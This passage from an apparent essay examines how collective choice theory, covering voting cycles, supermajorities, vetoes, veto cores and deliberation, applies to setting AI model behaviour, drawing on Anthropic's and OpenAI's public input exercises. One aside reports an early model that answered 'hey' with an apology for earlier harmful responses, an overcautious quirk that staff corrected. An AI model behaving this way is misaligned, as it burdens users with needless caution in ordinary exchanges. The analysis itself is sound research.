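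| | Anthropic, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the questions | Anthropic and its partner | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Who could propose text | Participants and the organisers | A reasoning model or an OpenAI researcher | Anthropic's authors, with comments from outside experts and earlier Claude models |
| How answers were combined | A formula that rewarded agreement across two opinion groups | A search for gaps between participants' rankings and the Spec | No formal rule described |
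| Who decided what to adopt | The research team, using a cut-off it had chosen | OpenAI's internal review | Anthropic |

In Romer and Rosenthal's model, a setter proposes and voters approve. The two public exercises reversed these roles, with the public suggesting changes through its answers and the developer deciding which to approve. This gives the developer a veto as well as control of the agenda.

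The 2023 exercise gave participants the most freedom to propose their own statements about how an AI should behave. The 1,002 participants were a sample of US adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, and all had some familiarity with generative AI. They voted on short statements and could add their own after casting 30 votes. The organisers supplied the first 21 statements, basing seven of them on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants submitted 1,127 statements. The Collective Intelligence Project removed duplicates and statements it judged irrelevant, offensive or unworkable, which left 275.

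The organisers then used a clustering algorithm to sort voters into two opinion groups. They scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. The cut-off was about 0.723, roughly equivalent to 85 per cent agreement in each group. The researchers chose this cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's own, because they thought training was more likely to work if the two texts were similar.

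This formula protects minorities, but its rankings depend on how the algorithm draws the groups. Suppose 80 per cent of each group agrees with one statement, while all of the first group and 65 per cent of the second agree with another. The scores are 0.64 and 0.65, so the second statement ranks higher. If the algorithm had split the second group into two similar halves, the scores would have been 0.51 and 0.42, and the first statement would have ranked higher. A coordinated bloc large enough to form its own group could also block almost any statement by refusing to agree with it.

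After the vote, the researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for training, so participants did not vote on the final principles. Anthropic acknowledges that keeping duplicates would in some sense have reflected majority opinion better, and says it is unsure whether it made the right choice. Early versions of the models also proved annoying (one answered "hey" with an apology for its earlier harmful responses), so Anthropic's staff changed the balance of the training data.

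The public model and a comparison model trained on Anthropic's principles differed only in their constitutions. Huang and colleagues found that the public model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, while the two were about equally helpful and did equally well in maths and language tests. These results can't show how much influence the public had, because about half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped and the tests didn't directly measure how well either model followed its principles.

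The public constitution also left out statements on which the two groups disagreed, such as those about whether an AI should put the common good before individual liberty. When that question comes up, the model's response depends on the starting model and the rest of its training, which participants didn't vote on.

OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts. It chose prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, generated three of the responses to represent a range of opinions, and took the fourth from GPT-4o. Participants also explained their choices and could write their own criteria, but they didn't review the Spec.

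A reasoning model ranked the same responses according to its interpretation of the Spec, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80 per cent of the time. This figure depends partly on the choice of model, since the Spec leaves room for interpretation and OpenAI had previously trained this model on data related to human preferences. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

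OpenAI then tested two ways of turning the gaps into proposals. In one, a reasoning model suggested changes and kept those that brought the rankings closer to the participants' own. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted the changes. The researcher recognised that participants would want a model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. Internal reviewers adopted some proposals, deferred others and set some aside. They also weighed matters that participants hadn't considered, such as whether a permissive rule could enable mass manipulation. Catching such risks is a good reason to have a review, but it also makes the public's answers only one input to the decision. OpenAI did not check the final proposals with participants, and says its interpretation may not match what they meant.

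Anthropic's 2026 constitution gives the developer the most direct control. The company calls the document the "final authority" on how it wants Claude to behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists "several Claude models" among its authors, and Willison (2026) noted that two of the fifteen outside reviewers named in the acknowledgements are Catholic clergy. Claude uses the document to rank possible responses, and Anthropic can train later models on those rankings. Earlier models therefore help write and apply the constitution, but Anthropic decides which of their comments and rankings to use.

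## Restrictions that restore a stable target, and what each costs

A developer can keep majority voting and still get a stable target by limiting what people vote on, how many votes a change needs, or who has to agree to it. A structure-induced equilibrium is an outcome that is stable only because the rules limit which changes people may propose or pass. In 1979, the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle described how legislatures produce such equilibria through committees, jurisdictions that confine each committee to certain issues, and amendment rules. Maximal lotteries and directional equilibria instead replace the majority vote itself.

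Any point in the core remains stable under such limits, because they can only remove challengers. The core is empty for groups A, B and C, with ideal points at (0,0), (6,0) and (3,6), so the limits alone determine which behaviours are stable.

### One issue at a time

The simplest restriction is to let people vote on only one issue at a time. In the resulting equilibrium, the outcome on each issue is what the majority would choose if the outcomes on all the other issues stayed fixed. Gerald Kramer and Shepsle defined this equilibrium independently, according to *Majority Voting in Multidimensional Policy Spaces* (De Donder, Le Breton and Peluso, 2010).

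The three groups' median is 3 on caution and 0 on frankness, so the result is (3,0). No majority wants to change the position on either axis alone. Groups A and C would both prefer (2,1), but nobody may propose changing both positions at once. Because what each group wants on one axis doesn't depend on the other, one vote per axis is enough and the order doesn't matter. A developer could apply this method by holding a separate vote on each section of the document that sets out how its model should behave.

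The result depends on how the developer defines the issues. The developer could instead ask how much the assistant should add unprompted (caution plus frankness) and whether those additions should be opinions or warnings (frankness minus caution). These questions rotate the axes by 45 degrees without changing anyone's preferences.

| Group | Caution | Frankness | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
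| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 6 | −6 |
| C | 3 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Median | 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

A sum of 6 and a difference of 0 give (3,3). C is now 3 units from the model instead of 6, while A and B are each 4.2 units away instead of 3. Other rotations can put caution anywhere from 1.2 to 4.8 and frankness anywhere from 0 to 3, though not in every combination. A developer who knows what each group wants can therefore influence the outcome by choosing the questions.

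Voting on issues separately also rules out compromises across issues. Suppose three groups want caution and frankness set at (2,2), (3,3) and (4,4). The group at (4,4) cares mostly about caution and the group at (2,2) mostly about frankness. Separate votes give (3,3), but both outer groups would welcome slightly more caution in exchange for slightly less frankness. De Donder and colleagues show that when people differ along a single scale, and the relative importance of the two issues changes steadily along it, there is usually a combined change that almost everyone supports, whatever the present policy.

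If people's views on one issue depend on another, the order of voting can matter too. De Donder and colleagues analyse votes on the type and the quantity of a public service, where people want less of it if they dislike the type. Voting on quantity first gives the Kramer–Shepsle outcome. If people vote on type first, the result affects whose vote will be decisive on quantity, so they may vote strategically on type. The same could happen if people voted on how an assistant expresses opinions and how often.

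If the separate votes are instead held simultaneously, someone who wants an assistant to discuss risky drugs only if it also gives safety advice has to guess whether the safety advice will pass. Ahn and Oliveros (2010), in *Combinatorial Voting*, point out that this person should guess as if their own vote decides the result, since otherwise their vote makes no difference.

Majority votes on separate statements can contradict one another. Suppose people vote on three statements: the assistant should fully answer questions about drugs, a full answer must include doses, and the assistant should state doses. A third of people accept all three, another third accept only the first, and the rest accept only the second. Each position is consistent, but majorities accept the first two statements and reject the third. *The Condorcet set* studies a remedy in which people vote on the statements in sequence,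 and a majority decides each one unless earlier results already settle it. In this example, the result on the last statement always goes against the majority, so whoever sets the order chooses which majority to overrule.

### Supermajorities and defaults

Requiring more votes for a change makes existing behaviour harder to replace. Greenberg (1979), in *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives*, found exactly how many votes are enough. If the policy space has m dimensions and changes need d of n votes, some behaviour is certain to be undefeated, whatever people want, if and only if

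d > n · m / (m + 1)

This assumes that the policy space is closed, bounded and convex, and that preferences are continuous and convex. The required share is more than two-thirds in two dimensions, three-quarters in three and about 91 per cent in ten.

With Euclidean preferences in two dimensions, there is always a point where every line through it has at least a third of people on each side, counting those on the line. The supporters of any given change from that point all lie strictly on one side of such a line, so at most two-thirds of the public can support it.

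Greenberg's result for choosing from a finite list is easier to prove. To rule out cycles among T finished models, a change must require more than (T − 1)/T of the votes. A person with consistent preferences can support at most T − 1 of the T steps in a cycle, so at least one step has the support of no more than (T − 1)/T of the voters. For ten models, the threshold must be above 90 per cent.

The three groups are the worst case in two dimensions. *Ideology and existence of 50%-majority equilibria in multidimensional spatial voting models* (Crès and Ünver, 2005) describes Greenberg's construction, which puts one voter at each corner of a triangle, or of its counterpart in more dimensions. Two of the three groups can always agree on a change, so requiring exactly two-thirds doesn't help. The next possible threshold is unanimity, under which no point in the triangle can be defeated. A model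 that starts at A's, B's or C's ideal point therefore stays there.

Even when a default is bad for everyone, its replacement depends on who makes the proposal. All three groups would leave (3,−4) for (1.1,0), which is close to what A wants, or for (3,3.9), which suits C much better.

Less extreme rules have the same drawback. *On the Egalitarian Weights of Nations* (2012) notes that supermajority rules on a single dimension typically leave an interval of positions undefeated. Suppose five equal groups want caution levels of 0, 1, 3, 5 and 6. Under simple majority rule, only 3 is stable. If a change needs the support of four groups, every level from 1 to 5 is stable. A model that starts at 6 will then end up above 4, and one that starts at 0 will end up below 2, even though the public is the same.

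If views aren't split into separate camps, a lower threshold may be enough. Caplin and Nalebuff give conditions under which no change from the average ideal point can win 64 per cent of the votes, in any number of dimensions. The conditions hold, for example, if the density of opinion halfway between any two points is at least the geometric mean of the densities at those points. A bell-shaped distribution and a population spread evenly over a triangle both satisfy this. In the triangle, the largest majority against the average is five-ninths, or about 56 per cent. Three separate blocs violate the condition because nobody's ideal point lies between them, and two-thirds of the public would vote to replace the average.

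A developer could therefore adopt a 64 per cent rule for amending its model's constitution, but it would first have to check whether people fall into separate camps. Anthropic's 2023 exercise used a much higher threshold, with issues left out of the constitution by default. A high threshold can also let a minority stop a harmful mistake from being corrected, so the developer would probably need an exception for emergencies, and someone would have to decide what counts as an emergency.

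### Vetoes and limits on proposals

Suppose a change needs a majority that includes group A, so B and C can't change anything without A. A and B would both vote to change any behaviour that isn't on the line between their ideal points, and the same is true of A and C. The two lines meet only at A's ideal point, (0,0), so that is the only stable target.

A can also get there one approved change at a time:

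| Change | In favour |
|---|---|
| (3,2) to (3,0) | A and B |
| (3,0) to (0.6,1.2) | A and C |
| (0.6,1.2) to (0.6,0) | A and B |
| (0.6,0) to (0.12,0.24) | A and C |

B and C each gain from the changes they support, but both end up much farther from the model than they were when it was at (3,2). A developer is in A's position if changes need its consent and that of at least one of two public panels. Giving every group a veto means that changes require unanimity, so again no point in the triangle can be defeated.

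An exclusive right to propose has the same effect as a veto if A proposes only changes that it likes. Dividing this right by issue spreads power more widely, but it can leave everyone stuck with a bad outcome. Suppose only B may propose changes to caution and only C may propose changes to frankness. A majority must approve each proposal, and nobody may amend it. Any combination of caution from 3 to 6 and frankness from 0 to 6 is then stable. This includes (6,6), although all three groups would prefer (5,5). B won't propose less caution, C won't propose less frankness, and neither may propose both changes together. Something similar could happen if separate teams at an AI company had exclusive control over different sections of a model's specification.

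The developer could instead allow only proposals along a single line. If it fixes frankness at 2 and lets people vote only on caution, (3,2) becomes a Condorcet winner among the behaviours on offer. If it offers a single setting that raises caution and frankness equally from zero, the winner is (3,3).

Crès and Ünver offer a more hopeful version of this idea. They start from Greenberg's worst case with many issues but assume that candidates' positions vary along far fewer dimensions, as when a left–right ideology links many policies. If chance determines how the issues are linked, the average ideal point becomes stable under simple majority rule as the number of issues and voters grows, because views that were far apart in many dimensions look nearly balanced when projected onto a few. They suggest this is one reason why constitutions and company charters manage with supermajorities that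 rarely exceed 70 per cent. But their result requires that nobody steer the links between issues, and a developer steers them by designing the dial.

### The proportional veto core

A rule can also return a set of acceptable outcomes and leave the final choice to a later step. The proportional veto core, which Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981, gives each coalition the power to exclude a share of the options equal to its share of the population. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, adapt it to written statements, of which there are endlessly many. They assume that options come from a probability distribution D, such as the output of a language model. A coalition T blocks an option if all its members prefer some set of alternatives S to it and

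D(S) > 1 − |T|/n + ε

Here D(S) is the probability that a draw from D falls in S, n is the number of people, and ε is a small allowance that makes blocking harder. If ε is zero, 30 per cent of people can block an option when they all prefer more than 70 per cent of the alternatives to it.

For any positive ε, there is always an option that no coalition can block. Suppose each of the n people in turn strikes out their least favourite remaining options, up to a share (1 − ε)/n of the total. A share ε is left, and no coalition can block any option in it. If ε is zero and there are infinitely many options, there may be no such option.

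Suppose the candidate behaviours are spread evenly over the triangle and ε is zero. A and B can each exclude everything more than about 4.7 units from their ideal points, and C can exclude everything more than about 5.1 units from its own. Pairs of groups can exclude a little more. Along the line where caution is 3, the remaining behaviours have frankness between about 0.9 and 3.2. The average, (3,2), is therefore acceptable, but C excludes (3,0), the result of voting on each axis separately. Majorities would still vote to replace any of the remaining behaviours, so the exclusions prevent extreme outcomes but do not provide majority stability.

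The guarantee depends heavily on D. Suppose 90 per cent of the candidates are copies of A's ideal point, (0,0), and the other 10 per cent are copies of (3,2). A can block (3,2) because A prefers 90 per cent of the candidates to it. B and C make up two-thirds of the public, but they can't block (0,0) because they prefer only 10 per cent of the candidates to it.

Chooi and colleagues consider sensitivity to the distribution D useful if D is fair. If a language model writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority, the minority can block the insult even if a slight majority likes it. The Habermas machine, an AI tool that drafts group statements from people's opinions, chooses among its drafts with a majoritarian voting rule that ignores exact copies, so it could choose the insult here. Chooi and colleagues suggest drawing statements from a neutral model, or from one that answers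 as a randomly chosen member of the public would. Either approach gives whoever builds the generator considerable power.

*Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026) studies a family of rules between the proportional veto core and a rule that weights options by how many people rank them first. Weighting by first choices would reverse the result with the copies, making (3,2) acceptable and (0,0) unacceptable. But it gives majorities more power, so in a choice between two options, 51 per cent of people could always exclude the other 49 per cent's favourite.

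Chooi and colleagues give a simple procedure for finding an acceptable statement: draw a batch of statements, ask a random person to remove the worst, and repeat with another person until one statement remains. The number of queries doesn't depend on the size of the population, but it grows roughly as 1/ε², and they prove that no method can do substantially better in the worst case. For an ε of 0.1 and a 95 per cent chance of success, their formula requires about 10,800 statements. If people can only compare two statements at a time, the process takes nearly 60 million comparisons.

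Smaller samples did well in the experiments, but a language model generated both the statements and the preferences. Language models that wrote a compromise directly also did well, except when they were poorly matched to the population.

### Collective consent

The proportional veto core does not account for whether people find an option acceptable. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) ask people what they find acceptable as well as what they prefer. They give three reasons to exclude an option: too few people accept it, it disproportionately burdens a minority, or a clearly better option exists.

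Their preferred rule, the approval-weighted veto core, lets only people who find an option unacceptable help to block it. A coalition's power to block an option is its size divided by the number of people who accept that option. A minority of s people out of n can therefore always exclude a share s/(n − s) of the options. In a population of 100, that is 25 per cent for a minority of 20 and 67 per cent for a minority of 40. An option can pass only if at least half the people accept it. If any options are acceptable to everyone, a further filter ensures that only those pass.

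The outcome depends on how tolerant people are. If each of the three groups accepts any behaviour within 4 units of its ideal, all three accept (3,2) and a small region above it, and the filter excludes everything else. If each accepts only behaviours within 2.9 units, no two groups accept the same behaviour, so the rule returns nothing and the developer still needs a default.

Dong and colleagues tested their rules on data that included 319 sets of four AI responses to ethical prompts. In 50 sets, accepting every response with majority approval let in at least one that a minority should have been able to block under proportional veto power. A rule that protected minorities but set no minimum level of support accepted, in 52 sets, a response that most people rejected. The approval-weighted rule avoided both problems, as their theorems guarantee.

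In 175 of the 319 sets, everyone accepted at least one response. This is encouraging for AI developers, but the figure is probably inflated because flagging a response as unacceptable was optional. The analysis also assumes that people honestly report what they find unacceptable. Someone could help block an option by falsely calling it unacceptable, and Dong and colleagues leave open how well their rules resist this.

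This approach is better for setting limits on an AI's behaviour than for giving it a complete target. A developer could treat the surviving set as the limits of what is acceptable and choose within it, but the developer would then control every choice that the public's objections leave open.

### Deliberation

Discussing the issues first may also make people's preferences easier to aggregate, even if they still disagree. If they come to see an issue as a choice along one scale, their preferences become single-peaked and majority cycles disappear.

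Suppose A ranks three behaviours X, Y, Z; B ranks them Z, X, Y; and C ranks them Y, Z, X. If discussion leads C to put X ahead of Z, everyone's ranking fits a scale with X between Y and Z, and X becomes the Condorcet winner. If it instead leads A to put Z ahead of Y, the rankings fit a scale with Z in the middle, and Z wins. Whoever frames the discussion can therefore influence which compromise wins without changing anyone's first choice.

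Christian List and colleagues tested this idea in 2013 with data from deliberative polls, which survey a sample of citizens before and after they discuss a topic using balanced information. Preferences came closer to being single-peaked after discussion, and the effect was larger on issues that had received less public attention. People didn't generally agree more about what to do. These results support the view that discussion can reduce cycles, but they also suggest that the effect will be weakest on the controversial questions where AI developers most need it.

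AI tools may make such discussions cheaper to run. Chooi and colleagues report that participants' views converged and became less polarised during tests of the Habermas machine in a citizens' assembly.

However, discussion doesn't always reach a conclusion. *A Formal Theory of Democratic Deliberation* (Chung and Duggan, 2020) treats each argument as a ranking of the possible positions. In "myopic" discussion, any argument that favours a new position over the current one is enough to replace it. If the three groups' rankings of X, Y and Z were three arguments, such a discussion could cycle through the positions forever, just as majority votes do.

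Cycles disappear if participants have to use each argument consistently. In constructive discussion, once an argument has justified one position, people can use it again only for a position that ranks higher by the same argument. The discussion then ends at the position that ranks highest by one of the arguments. But in this example that position could be X, Y or Z, depending on the order in which people raise the arguments.

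Chung and Duggan get a unique result from a debate between two people with exactly opposite preferences. The outcome is the median of the arguments' top positions, as ordered by the debaters' preferences. If one debater ranks the positions X, Y, Z and the other Z, Y, X, the debate ends at Y wherever it starts. But this stability comes from choosing debaters who disagree along a single line. The result also depends on how many arguments favour each position. Two more for Z would move it from Y to Z, so whoever decides what counts as a separate argument has some control over the outcome.

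### Idealised preferences

A more ambitious hope is that people would agree if they were better informed and had thought longer. Something like this happens in McMurray's model, where voters have a common interest but different information about several issues. Candidates could divide along many lines, but the only stable equilibrium groups together logically related issues, so political conflict reduces to one dimension. The model gives good reason to expect information to help when people disagree about facts, but it doesn't show that people with different values would converge.

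Partial convergence wouldn't restore a core. If better information moved the ideal points of A, B and C halfway towards their average, the triangle would keep its shape, so majorities would still cycle. But the yolk's radius would fall from 1.85 to 0.93, and less would be at stake in each vote.

In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) propose aligning powerful AI with the "will of humanity", which they define as everyone's deliberate preferences over all possible futures. They acknowledge that turning these preferences into a single decision requires an aggregation function, but don't commit to one. Idealising preferences also makes developers harder to hold accountable. If a developer trains a model on what people would want after ideal reflection, people's actual objections no longer prove the model wrong, and whoever predicts the results of that reflection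 gains power over the target.

The table lists what each restriction secures and who gains from it, before any dispute about who should choose the restrictions.

| Restriction | Meaning of stability secured | Who gains power |
|---|---|---|
| Voting on one issue at a time | Majority stability against changes to a single issue; also procedural stability if the issues don't interact | Whoever defines the issues, and whoever orders them if they interact |
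| Supermajority above Greenberg's threshold | No coalition large enough to make a change would replace the target | Whoever sets the default, and minorities large enough to block |
| 64 per cent rule, without separate camps | The same, for the average ideal point | Whoever sets the default, and minorities of more than 36 per cent |
| Veto for one group | No majority that includes the veto holder would replace its ideal point | The veto holder |
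| Exclusive rights to propose on each issue | No permitted proposal would pass | Whoever holds those rights, and whoever sets the default |
| Proposals along a single line | Majority stability among the behaviours on offer | Whoever chooses the line |
| Proportional veto core | No coalition can use its share of veto power to exclude the outcome | Minorities, and whoever generates the options |
| Collective consent | Limits on acceptable behaviour that respect majorities and minorities | People who accept little, and whoever chooses within the limits |
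| Deliberation | Majority stability, if views become single-peaked | Whoever frames the discussion |
| Idealised preferences | None without full convergence or a further rule | Whoever predicts what people would want |

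## Who chooses the restrictions, and whether one stable target is wanted

People who can't agree on how a model should behave might still agree to vote on one issue at a time, which gives a stable result. But then they have to define the issues. The table shows three ways of defining them for groups A, B and C, whose ideal points are at (0,0), (6,0) and (3,6). The last three columns give each group's distance from the outcome.

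| Questions put to the vote | Outcome | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caution; frankness | (3, 0) | 3.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| 3 × caution − frankness; caution + 3 × frankness | (1.5, 1.5) | 2.1 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Caution + frankness; frankness − caution | (3, 3) | 4.2 | 4.2 | 3.0 |

Each outcome is stable as long as the questions stay the same. But the groups now cycle over rules instead of behaviours. A and C would change the questions to move from (3,0) to (1.5,1.5), B and C would change them again to get to (3,3), and A and B would then restore the original questions.

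### Riker's objection

Riker (1980), in *Implications from the Disequilibrium of Majority Rule for the Study of Institutions*, drew a general conclusion from problems of this kind. The argument has four premises:

1. When majority preferences have no equilibrium, stable outcomes come from institutions, which limit what people may propose or pass.
2. Different institutions lead to different outcomes.
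3. People can roughly foresee these outcomes, and they favour the institutions whose outcomes they like.
4. People also choose their institutions collectively.

People who disagree about outcomes therefore also disagree about rules, and if a simple majority can change the rules, the rules can cycle too. Riker called institutions "congealed tastes" and "unstable constants". Institutions outlast single decisions, but anyone who expects to do better under different rules can challenge them.

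Like McKelvey's theorems, this argument shows that a majority could usually gain from a change, but not that anyone will make it. Many institutions last for generations, and there are several possible reasons.

### Why rules last

One reason is that a campaign to change the rules takes effort, and if it fails, those in power may punish the people behind it. McKelvey's theorems don't include either deterrent. Suppose each group supports a change of questions only if it brings the outcome at least 0.6 units closer. A and C would still leave (3,0), and A and B would still leave (3,3). But B would gain only 0.5 from the move from (1.5,1.5) to (3,3), so the rules that produce (1.5,1.5) survive. If the groups require a gain of 1.3 units, all three sets of rules survive, and the outcome depends on which set came first.

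Uncertainty also protects existing rules, because a rule, unlike an ordinary vote, applies to many later decisions that nobody can foresee. In *The Rules of the Game*, Shepsle (2016) suggests that US senators have often kept the filibuster, which lets a minority block a bill by prolonging debate, because they expected to need it themselves. He cites work by Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik showing that people may reject a change even when they know that most of them would benefit. Suppose 40 per cent of people know that a new rule will help them. The other 60 per cent know only that it will help a third of them and hurt the rest by the same amount. Each of them expects to lose on balance, so the rule fails by 60 to 40, although it would have helped 60 per cent of the population.

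This protection weakens as people learn what a rule does. In *Estudiando las instituciones* (2007), a translation of a 1989 article, Shepsle calls an institution renegotiation-proof if no group with the power to change it ever wants to, even after experience has shown who gains. He believes virtually no institution meets this standard. His example is the philosopher John Rawls's idea that people would choose just institutions if they didn't know their own place in society. Once they find out, enough of them may be dissatisfied to force a change.

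People may also value a procedure for its own sake. Grofman and Uhlaner distinguish six kinds of stability, including "outcome stability", in which voters accept results as binding, and "system stability", in which they generally accept the basic rules. Neither kind requires a core. C does badly when caution and frankness are voted on separately, but if it regards those separate votes as fair, it may still refuse to help A change the questions. This reply challenges the premise that people judge rules only by their outcomes, but it is hard to test because a group that respects a rule will often behave the same way as one that finds the rule too difficult to change.

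The history of the US Senate gives some support to both sides. Under the Senate's rules, the rules themselves carry over from one Congress to the next, and ending debate on a rule change takes a two-thirds vote. According to Shepsle, senators tried to weaken the filibuster at the start of almost every Congress from 1949, but failed for decades. In 1975, reformers proposed to end debate on a rule change by simple majority. The majority leader objected that this broke the rules, but a majority voted to set the objection aside, and the vice-president, who was presiding, treated that vote as permission to go ahead. The majority had shown that it could override the two-thirds requirement, but the Senate then chose a compromise that kept it for rule changes and made it easier to end debate on ordinary business.

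### A developer that can rewrite its own rules

Riker's objection applies differently to a company with a single decision-maker. If that person's preferences are consistent, they won't cycle, so the target may be stable, but it will be the target that person wants. The problem is then whether the company can commit to any other target.

Shepsle (2005), in *Rational Choice Institutionalism*, describes a child who owns the bat and ball and insists that any ball hit into the creek counts as a home run. The other children accept this because they want to play. Rules are fragile when one player has this much power, and a developer that can rewrite its model's constitution is in the same position. If it promises to follow a public vote, the promise lasts only as long as the developer wants to keep it.

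The forces that preserve a legislature's rules are probably weaker in an AI company. Retraining costs money, and breaking a published promise may drive away users and staff, but the company can decide for itself whether a change is worth it. Uncertainty about a change is also less of an obstacle, because the company can train a trial model on a new constitution and test it before deciding. Public attachment to a procedure would help mainly by making the procedure harder to abandon. If the company's leaders disagree among themselves about several issues, Riker's original problem also arises within the company.

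An outside body can provide the enforcement that a self-governing group lacks. A legislature can't take itself to court for changing its own rules, but a court can hold a company to a contract or a statute. How much an outside body limits the developer depends on what that body controls. Suppose every change needs the consent of the developer and of two of the three groups on a public panel. If the developer's ideal point is inside the groups' triangle, the panel offers little protection, because the developer, like an agenda setter, can always find two groups that will approve a move towards that point.

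The panel is more useful against a developer that wants something no group wants, such as (3,−4), because it can keep a model that starts at (3,0) from moving. But if the model is already at (3,−2), the panel can't return it to (3,0) without the developer's consent.

A panel that could write the constitution would have more power over the developer. But it would also have to choose its own voting rule, and someone would have to choose its members. Riker's objection therefore still applies to an outside body, though such a body increases the number of people who have to agree before the rules change.

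### Whether minorities benefit from instability

Some political theorists think it can be good for majority decisions to be unstable. Pluralists argue that democracies last when people's divisions cut across one another, so that those who lose on one issue win on others. Miller (1983), in *Pluralism and Social Choice*, pointed out that these crosscutting divisions are essentially the patterns of preference that make majority choices unstable. A group that loses today has a reason to keep accepting the system if it can hope to win later.

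Miller (1992) made part of this argument precise in *Pluralism, Separable Preferences, and Social Choice*. A permanent loser is someone on the losing side of every pairwise vote. If such a person exists, the majority relation is the exact reverse of that person's ranking, so it has no cycle, because the ranking has none. A cycle therefore guarantees that nobody loses every vote. In the earlier cycle among behaviours X, Y and Z, for example, each group wins two of the three votes. But majority preferences can also be free of cycles when nobody is a permanent loser.

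Cross-cutting divisions help minorities even without a cycle. Suppose 60 per cent of people want a more cautious assistant, 60 per cent want a franker one, and the majority gets its way on both. On average, people get what they want on 60 per cent of issues, however the two majorities overlap. But the overlap determines who loses:

| How the two majorities overlap | Win on both | Win on one | Lose on both |
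|---|---|---|---|
| The same people | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| Independently | 36% | 48% | 16% |
| As little as possible | 20% | 80% | 0% |

A cycle arises if enough of the people who win on only one issue care more about the one they lose. In the independent case, a majority would reverse both decisions together if this were true of more than about 71 per cent of the people in the middle column. Voting on one issue at a time would then restore the original decisions.

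The political scientist Anthony McGann goes further and argues that simple majority rule protects the worst-off minority better than any supermajority rule. Suppose three people are at A's ideal point, three at B's and two at C's. If a change needs five of the eight votes, any two camps can pass it together. If it needs six, only A's and B's camps can, and C's camp loses all its influence.

McGann's general argument is based on the worst outcome that a person could be unable to overturn, even with allies. Under majority rule, group A can join B or C to overturn anything except its own ideal point. If changes require unanimity, A could be stuck with C's ideal point, 6.7 units from its own. Requiring more votes can only make the worst case worse. Someone who didn't know which group they would belong to, and wanted to avoid the worst case, should therefore choose majority rule.

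This is a strong argument against assuming that supermajority requirements protect minorities in general, since they protect the minorities that like the existing rules. But A's power to overturn a bad outcome doesn't prevent B and C from overturning a good one. Minorities also need potential allies, and they have none if the same 60 per cent of people win on every issue.

It is also less clear that cycling would protect anyone in AI training. Political minorities can bargain, for example by trading support on an issue they care little about for support on one that matters to them. Annotators who compare pairs of responses can't do this. To get the same protection, groups of users would need organisations to represent them and regular chances to reopen earlier decisions.

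### Predictability and fixing values too early

Changing the target often also causes problems. A hospital that uses a model to answer patients' questions needs to know that the model's level of caution won't change every month. For many users, a reasonable, stable target is better than a series of targets that each please a slightly different majority.

But a target that is very hard to change can preserve today's majority view after the majority has changed its mind. In the earlier example, five equal groups want caution levels of 0, 1, 3, 5 and 6, and a change needs the support of four. If the model is at 3 and every group's preferred level later rises by 2, the model stays at 3 because only three groups want to raise it. Simple majority rule would move it to 5.

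Values can also change while the text stays the same. McGann points out that a supermajority rule protects a law's wording, but the law's effects depend on interpretation, technology and social customs. This seems especially important for AI, because an instruction to do what the user asks has different consequences for a chatbot than for an agent that can spend the user's money. If developers use current models to judge the answers of later ones, today's interpretation could persist without anyone voting to keep it.

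A sensible compromise would be to keep the target fixed between scheduled revisions, as a government serves a fixed term between elections, and to make it fairly easy to change at each revision. Each revision would give minorities another chance to change the target, and users would know when to expect changes. Someone would still have to set the schedule and decide which protections, if any, should be harder to change than the rest.

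### Several models instead of one

If people want different assistants, a developer could let the model adapt to each user or community. Suppose every assistant has the same level of caution, because an incautious assistant can harm other people, but each group chooses its own level of frankness and cares only about the assistant it uses. The vote on caution has a stable result of 3, so A and B get (3,0) and C gets (3,6). All three groups are better off than with a single model at (3,2).

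This removes the collective choice about frankness, but the groups still have to decide which matters to share. If they instead share one level of frankness and each choose their own level of caution, the shared level is 0. A and B then get exactly what they want, and C is 6 units from its ideal. Two of the three groups would vote for this arrangement. Setting limits on several matters at once could also bring back the cycles that personalisation was meant to avoid.

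Even if each community had its own model, members of a community would disagree with one another. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to gender-related prompts for qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness. Raters disagreed in 85.3 per cent of cases, although this counts even a one-point difference on a five-point scale. Within each gender, political and ethnic group they compared, agreement about toxicity was modest, between 0.33 and 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A model for conservatives or for women would therefore still have to combine conflicting preferences.

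They also trained separate models on the ratings of different groups. Models trained on liberal participants' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points better on emotional awareness than those trained on conservative participants' ratings, and models trained on white participants' ratings scored 4.7 points better on it than those trained on Black participants' ratings. On toxicity, models trained on female participants' ratings scored 3.4 points better than those trained on male participants' ratings. This shows that the choice of group affects a model's behaviour. But another language model did the scoring, and it applied one standard to every group's model. The groups had rated the same answers differently, so choosing that standard is itself a judgment about whose view is right.

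How the researchers handled disagreement mattered more than the choice of group. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by about 53 per cent more than training on the majority's rating. Some of this advantage may come from having more training data, but the result suggests that a developer can lose useful information by settling disagreements before training.

Two other proposals avoid choosing a single winning answer for each prompt. The AI could offer several reasonable answers, or the mix of its answers could match the mix of opinions in a population. But somebody still has to decide which answers count as reasonable, or which population to match.

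### Negotiated norms instead of preferences

A more radical response is to stop aggregating preferences. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences leave out much of what people's values mean, that some values may be impossible to measure on a common scale, and that the standard theory of rational choice provides no basis for judging which preferences are acceptable. They propose that an AI system should follow norms suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on these norms.

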